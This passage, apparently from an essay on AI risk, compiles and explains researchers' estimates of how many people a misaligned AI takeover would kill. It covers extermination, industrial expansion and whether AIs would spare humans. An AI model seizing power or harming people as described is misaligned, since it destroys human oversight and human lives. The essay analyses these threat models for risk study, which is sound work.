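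The size of the gift could also be misleading. A model that gave away $20 out of $100 might still give humans nothing after years of reflection, and one that kept all $100 might still spare them a billionth of a galaxy. Researchers could learn more by raising the sum from $100 to $100 billion. A model that always gave the same share would be closer to Greenblatt's picture of slight concern, while one that gave $20 each time would be closer to the AI that won't wait an hour.

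### How many people would a takeover kill?

Several people in this debate have estimated how many humans would die if misaligned AIs took power. John Clark Levin gave one of the highest figures in 2026. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander answers the slightly different question of whether the first AIs that humans could no longer stop would want to eliminate us.

| Source | Estimate |
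|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | About a 50% chance that a takeover kills billions |
| Soares, 2023 | Perhaps 90% that existing people end up dead, but unsure about going higher |
| Greenblatt, 2023 | 50% that a takeover kills over 99% of people, later revised to 20% |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | About 25% for extinction after a takeover, with half of humanity dying on average |
| Greenblatt, in a later comment | About 25% for something like extinction, and 35% that industrial growth kills over half of humanity |
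| Levin, 2026 | 89% of humanity dying on average after a takeover |
| Alexander | 20% that the first unstoppable AIs want to eliminate humanity |

These are rough guesses. In separate estimates from 2023, Christiano gave a 22 percent chance of a takeover and an 11 percent chance of a takeover that kills most humans, and he told readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure.

Greenblatt's 2025 estimate of the chance of human extinction combines about 15 percentage points from industrial expansion, 5 from the struggle for power and 4 from AIs that want people dead. In the other 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die, so on average roughly half of all people would die. He later put the chance that AIs would themselves care enough to keep humans alive at about 35 percent. He gives a 75 percent chance that trade with distant civilisations or aliens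 would provide enough incentive, if AIs respond to such deals and nobody offers more for a different outcome. A reader of Redwood Research's notes put the total chance that an AI would have even a slight motive to keep humans, from either source, at no more than 10 to 15 percent.

Levin expects either very few deaths or almost total extermination. He gives a 29 percent chance that AI kills everyone or leaves only a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8 percent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills less than 1 percent. His figure of 89 percent follows if takeovers happen only in the first two cases and kill half of humanity in the second. This calculation excludes cases where an AI takes power and kills hardly anyone, which Greenblatt considers possible.

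Levin argues that if an AI's industry began to ruin the planet, people would fight back, and would either stop it early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Little would prevent extermination once armies, hospitals and power grids had failed. He compares such a catastrophe to fatal airliner accidents, about half of which kill everyone on board. But an AI that wanted a sample of humans or a workforce could choose how many to keep, which nobody can do in a crash.

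All these estimates concern death, not how the survivors would live. Greenblatt would count people as dead if an AI rewired their brains to make them approve of it, but he would count someone as a survivor even if they spent the rest of their life in a shelter.
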